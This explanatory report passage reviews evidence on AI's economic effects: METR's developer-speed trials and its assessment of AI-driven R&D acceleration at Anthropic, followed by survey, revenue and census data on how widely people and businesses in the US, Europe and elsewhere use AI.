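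No single explanation covers all of this evidence. Unreliability explains why the gap widens as the required success rate rises, and weak judgement explains many of the errors that Epoch AI and OpenAI's researchers found. The choice of tasks makes benchmarks too easy, because they consist of tasks a machine can mark, but it makes Epoch AI's test harder than its work as a whole, because jobs that AI has already solved drop out of the test.

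### How much faster people work

An AI agent that can't complete a task alone may still save its user time, and METR has run randomized trials to measure this. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

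METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. The confidence intervals ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more for returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for new recruits, so neither result rules out a slight slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these results, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many more developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

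Some developers refuse to give up their AI tools for a trial, which probably makes AI look less useful than it is. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and didn't affect the rest, a trial that included everyone would show the average time falling by a third. If the half who benefit refused to take part, the trial would show no effect.

People's own estimates of the speed-up from AI are much higher. The AI Futures Project cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the geometric mean of the estimates was a fourfold speed-up. The project treats the bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.04 times, as roughly a lower bound. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a median estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast. The survey is weak evidence of the actual speed-up, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed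 them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a new design that does not require anyone to work without AI. The pilot, from November, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. All participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

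This is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but a small lead can produce a large time saving in work like this, because the easy improvements come first. If a script's running time falls from 60 minutes to 20 in the first four hours and only to 19 in the next four, a group that is slightly ahead will reach 19 minutes in about half the time. The task also has a perfectly clear goal, which suits AI. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the results don't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

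### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up research, an AI company's models should improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

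| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these ratios assume that a point on the index meant the same before and after October 2025, which critics of the index doubt. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

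Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this attribution substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

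Anthropic's measure makes a large contribution from AI plausible but does not prove it. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings. If that 26 per cent had taken people no time, the same staff could have done 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people led with Claude's help. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

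Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is believable, since a detailed account of how AI improved its research would be useful to rivals. But the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement, and Naam calls them irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

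METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

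The private evidence differs in emphasis from what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

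## How many people and businesses use general-purpose AI

Estimates of how many people and businesses use AI come from surveys, sales figures and companies' user counts, and they differ widely. In 2026, estimates of the share of businesses using AI ranged from a fifth to more than two thirds.

### Before ChatGPT

From 2015 to 2022, most people used AI without choosing to. It ranked their search results, filtered their spam, recommended videos and checked their card payments for fraud. Nearly all of these were narrow systems inside other products, so the number of AI users would have been about the same as the number of internet users.

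Firms were easier to survey, because somebody had to decide to buy or build the technology. The US Census Bureau asked 850,000 firms whether they used any of five technologies in 2017: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-guided vehicles. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that fewer than 6 per cent did. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to just over 18 per cent, because large firms were much more likely to use the technologies. The consultancy McKinsey, which surveys managers, put adoption at 20 per cent in 2017 and 50 per cent in 2022.

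AI had little visible effect on staffing between 2020 and 2022. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that U.S. businesses that had adopted AI or one of four other technologies most often said their number of workers hadn't changed over that period.

### ChatGPT's billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and has since announced these totals:

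| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 300 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| End of July 2026 | About 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) attributes the latest total to Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), but reached that number about seven months late.

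The number of weekly ChatGPT users tripled in the 14 months to February 2026, doubling about every 9 months. It then grew by a third in 8 months, a doubling time of about 19 months. ChatGPT gained roughly 40 million weekly users a month in both periods, so the line flattens on a logarithmic chart.

A weekly user is roughly an account that was active at least once in seven days. A person with separate work and home accounts can count twice, and someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. About one user in twelve pays. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports over 100 million paying users in December 2026.

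Google and Meta usually count monthly users, which gives higher numbers than a weekly count would because it includes people who come back only every few weeks. Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025, and Google announced 650 million for its Gemini app that October. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so its count includes many people who weren't looking for an AI assistant.

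Adding up the companies' totals would count many people several times. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that 49 per cent used AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. According to The Next Web (2026), 44 per cent had used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft Copilot, 14 per cent Meta AI, 8 per cent Grok, 6 per cent Claude and 3 per cent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 per cent, so the average chatbot user had tried more than two.

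Surveys of the same population can also disagree. Three months after Pew's survey, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65 per cent of US adults had used an "AI platform" in the past week, 16 points more than Pew had found. Other evidence doesn't support growth that fast, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the wording and in who took part.

### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

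The best-known evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). To compare generative AI with the personal computer (PC), the three economists borrowed the wording of a 1984 US government survey that asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. They asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a similar question about use outside work.

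The economists collected about 10,300 responses in August and November 2024 from adults aged 18 to 64 in a commercial online panel of 15 million people, which isn't a random sample of Americans. To correct for this, they set targets for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, and weighted the answers to match official labour statistics. They also discarded responses from people who rushed through the questions. A second survey with a different online panel gave nearly the same result, with 40.7 per cent using generative AI compared with 39.6 per cent in the first.

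| | Generative AI, two years after ChatGPT | PC, three years after the IBM PC |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40% | About 20% |
| Use at work (share of workers) | 27% | 25% |
| Use outside work | 34% | 5% |

The internet had reached about 20 per cent of Americans two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and 60 per cent after seven years.

Later versions of the results are more favourable to AI. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the estimate for late 2024 from 40 to 45 per cent, and concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work as well as overall. Two data series from the same survey, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, run to May 2026. Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* adds the August wave:

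| | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use (adults 18–64) | 44.6% | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Use for work (employed adults) | 33.3% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 40.5% |

Work use fell by nearly 5 points over the summer of 2026, which is odd. Each wave has roughly 3,300 employed respondents, so chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than 2 or 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting. Holidays don't explain the fall either, because work use rose between May and August in 2025. A change in the panel's membership may explain it. The year-on-year comparison is safer and shows a modest rise of 3 points.

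### Is the comparison fair?

Bick and colleagues acknowledge that low cost is a likely reason for AI's fast spread outside work. The IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, over $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT was free, and its users already had the equipment they needed. By 2022, 96.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

Price distorts the comparison less at work, because employees seldom paid for their office computers. In the 2024 version, AI and the PC had nearly equal adoption rates at work, although AI had been available for a year less. The revised figures widen AI's lead, but the gap is still much smaller than outside work. Most of AI's lead over the PC therefore comes from use outside work, where the difference in price mattered most.

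Facebook is another fair comparison for ChatGPT, since it was also free and ran on equipment people already had. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives Facebook's time to a billion users as eight and a half years. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six, presumably counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, rather than from its 2004 launch at Harvard. ChatGPT was faster by either figure, even though its users were counted weekly, a stricter measure than Facebook's monthly count. But only about 2.5 billion people were online when Facebook reached a billion users in 2012, compared with about 6 billion now. Facebook therefore had about 40 per cent of the world's internet users, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is about 20 per cent.

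The measured pace of adoption also depends on the starting dates. Bick and colleagues date the PC from 1981, although three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. They date generative AI from ChatGPT, although OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to selected customers since 2020. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. If generative AI is dated from GPT-3 instead, it took about six years to reach 61 per cent of American adults. That is close to the internet's pace and still much faster than the PC, which took 22 years to reach 70 per cent.

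The comparison also leaves out how much people use each technology. A bookkeeper who worked on a spreadsheet all day in 1984 counts as one user, and so does an employee who asks ChatGPT to reword an email once a month. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI in 1 to 5 per cent of all working hours in 2024. Nobody collected the same figure for computers in 1984, so the share of working hours spent on PCs may have grown faster than the share spent on AI, even though AI gained users faster.

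### From a few times a year to every day

Gallup, a polling company, asks employees how often they use AI at work. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports the results for the third quarter of 2025, from a survey of 23,068 workers. Gallup has published the same measures for August 2026.

| Use of AI at work | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
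| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Every day | 10% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60 per cent and occasional use by 18 per cent, so existing users are using AI more and new users are joining them.

Much of the disagreement between surveys of workers comes from how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults that summer and found that 45 per cent of workers used AI for work at least once a month. This falls between Gallup's 53 per cent for a few times a year and 32 per cent for a few times a week. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether they use generative AI for their job, without specifying how often, and 40.5 per cent said they do, which is also between Gallup's two figures.

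Workers spend much less time with AI than these percentages suggest. In August 2026, generative AI use took up 5.3 per cent of all working hours in the Harvard tracker, or about two hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives 6.3 per cent for May. Respondents said AI saved them time equal to 2.1 per cent of all working hours, or 50 minutes a week. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial with developers showed.

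The savings are also very uneven. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9 per cent of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. According to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users told Gallup that they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

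### A quarter of American businesses

The longest frequent record of AI use by businesses is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau sends it to about 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each one answers every twelve weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, sets out the three versions of the question about AI:

| In use from | What the bureau asks about the last two weeks |
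|---|---|
| September 2023 | Use of AI in producing goods or services |
| November 2025 | Use of AI in any business function |
| October 2026 | Use of "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function |

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that, under the survey question's original wording, the share of businesses that said they used AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. A law firm that used ChatGPT only for marketing could truthfully answer no to that question. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that a business that needs AI to make its product and one that has only automated its customer service both "use" AI, but in very different ways.

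When the bureau broadened the question in November 2025, the figure jumped to 17.3 per cent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces every result since the change. The new wording added about 7 points at once, as much as the next eleven months of growth. It therefore accounts for about half of the increase when the two series are joined, where AI use rises to two and a half times its starting level in a little over a year.

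The third wording follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence. The first two results after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have been about 24.9 and 25.2, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

In December, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited the investment bank Goldman Sachs in reporting that business use had risen 0.4 points to 25.0 per cent. The size of the rise suggests that Goldman measured it from the last result under the previous wording. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

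We can't use the two main wordings to measure how much AI use grew between 2023 and 2026, but we can compare the pace within each. Growth sped up from about 3 percentage points a year under the first wording to about 8 under the second. Proportional growth slowed a little, from a doubling every 17 months to one every 21. Neither is a good scale for a share that can't exceed 100 per cent. On an S-curve with that ceiling, the log odds of adoption rise by the same amount each year. They rose by 0.53 a year under the first wording and by 0.50 under the second, so the data fit an S-curve with no change of pace. At that rate, half of US businesses would be using AI around the start of 2029. The real ceiling may be lower, since some businesses may never have a use for AI.

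### Firms, workers and money

A survey that counts every business equally mostly reflects small businesses, so its results can differ widely from those of a survey that counts workers, even when both are correct. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers. One company employs 910 of them, and nine small firms employ 10 each. Only the large company uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 91 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it, and 30 per cent of workers use it themselves.

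In the United States, too, larger businesses are generally more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys up to October 2026, AI use was 40.7 per cent among businesses with at least 250 employees, 21.1 per cent among those with five to nine, and 23.3 per cent among the very smallest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

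Other measures differ in whom they cover and what they count:

| Source | Who is covered | What counts | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Use in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp | Businesses that use its payment services | Paying an AI company | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use, as reported by an executive | 69% |
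| McKinsey | Companies, as reported by managers | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks business use of AI through its customers' spending, so companies don't have to remember or define what they used. But its customers may not be typical, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The index also counts a company that buys one subscription the same as one that gives AI to its whole staff.

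For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies report any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that has not grown. McKinsey's figure for AI use was far higher, at 88 per cent in 2025, and use is still growing. A company can use AI without earning more from it, especially if competitors use it too and customers get the benefit as lower prices. The total effect on profit can also grow while the share of companies reporting one stays flat. If the same 37 companies in every hundred went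 from a 1 per cent gain to a 5 per cent gain, the total effect would grow fivefold.

### Differences between countries

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms seemed to find the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this contradiction to differences in the survey questions. European statisticians ask firms whether they use any of eight AI technologies for any purpose, whereas the American question covered only production until November 2025. Of the EU firms that report using AI, only about 21 per cent use it in production, while 35 per cent use it in marketing and sales.

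In early 2025, about 7 per cent of American firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4 per cent. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, 34 per cent of American firms would have been using AI for some purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands.

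However, when the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found only 17 per cent, half the predicted level. The European survey leaves out small firms, but that doesn't explain the shortfall, because excluding them from the American data makes little difference. The list of eight technologies may explain it, since a manager who says no to "Do you use AI?" may say yes to speech recognition. American surveys with more detailed questions also find higher rates, so the true American rate is probably above 17 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

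*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) examines why American workers use AI more than European workers do. Differences in the workforce and in how firms manage their staff explain much of the gap, which suggests that access to the technology isn't the main obstacle in Europe.

Business use of AI varies more within Europe than between Europe and the United States. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2025 that 42 per cent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 5 per cent in Romania.

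Estimates for the rest of the world are rougher. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute bases its estimates on activity on Microsoft's devices, adjusted for differences in internet access and device ownership. For the second half of 2025, it estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, 61 per cent in Singapore, 28 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent worldwide. The American figure is half of what Bick and colleagues found in their survey that autumn. The ranking of countries is therefore more informative than the levels, though it also depends on how well Microsoft's adjustments work in countries where most people go online by phone.

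### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticized forecasts based on scaling, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organizations. Each stage has its own obstacles, so adoption can take decades even when inventions come quickly.

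A laboratory can test a new method in days, but a product takes longer because it has to work reliably for people who use it in ways its developers didn't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in a hospital it missed two thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Regulators and cautious managers also slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason.

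Organizations adopt AI even more slowly, because the largest gains tend to come from changing how people work. Electricity is the classic example. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced it with one big electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, but this took about forty years and required new buildings, skills and management.

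Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more general methods reduce the effort of getting a computer to do a new task, but they deny that this removes the other delays. They also dispute the comparison with the PC because it ignores how many hours people spend using each technology and how much each one cost.

In 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, AI use took up about 5 per cent of American working hours, and few executives saw any effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use at work as widespread but shallow. We would expect this if workers had added a chatbot to their old jobs and employers had not yet redesigned the jobs around it.

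### The case for fast adoption

The electricity analogy is imperfect because a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a new building, whereas a business that already uses AI can switch to a better model by changing a setting. A new model can therefore reach hundreds of millions of people within days of its release, but this doesn't shorten the time it takes to reorganize a company.

Businesses have also been underestimating how soon they will adopt AI. The Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use it within six months. Use has now reached 25 per cent, which Lichtenberg reports is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted half a year ago. They now expect it to reach 28.2 per cent by the spring. Daily use has also grown in Gallup's surveys, another sign that adoption is deepening.

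Revenue has grown much faster than any count of users. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of American workers using generative AI for their job rose only from 37 to 40.5 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from competition. In 2026 Anthropic became the provider that the largest share of Ramp's customers pay for, while OpenAI levelled off, so Anthropic's growth overstates the market's. The rest comes mostly from customers who spend more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. At that rate, the researcher would use about $600,000 worth over 250 working days, as much as 2,500 subscribers paying $20 a month spend in a year. A few thousand such users can add more to a company's revenue than millions of new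 subscribers, but they would barely show up in a household survey.

Revenue therefore measures how intensively the heaviest users work with AI, but it is a poor measure of how many people use it. It is still important evidence against slow adoption, because customers seldom multiply their spending on something that doesn't help them. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the following quarter, but even at the lower rate revenue doubles in under six months.

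The AI industry's own spending is weaker evidence of adoption. Lichtenberg puts companies' AI-related capital spending at over $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. This money pays for data centres and chips that companies expect their customers to need, so it reflects confidence in future adoption more than current adoption.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or slightly under half a per cent a year. That gain would be worthwhile but modest, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the executives are forecasting how their own firms will respond to AI, and American businesses guessed too low even when asked the simpler question of whether they would be using it in six months.
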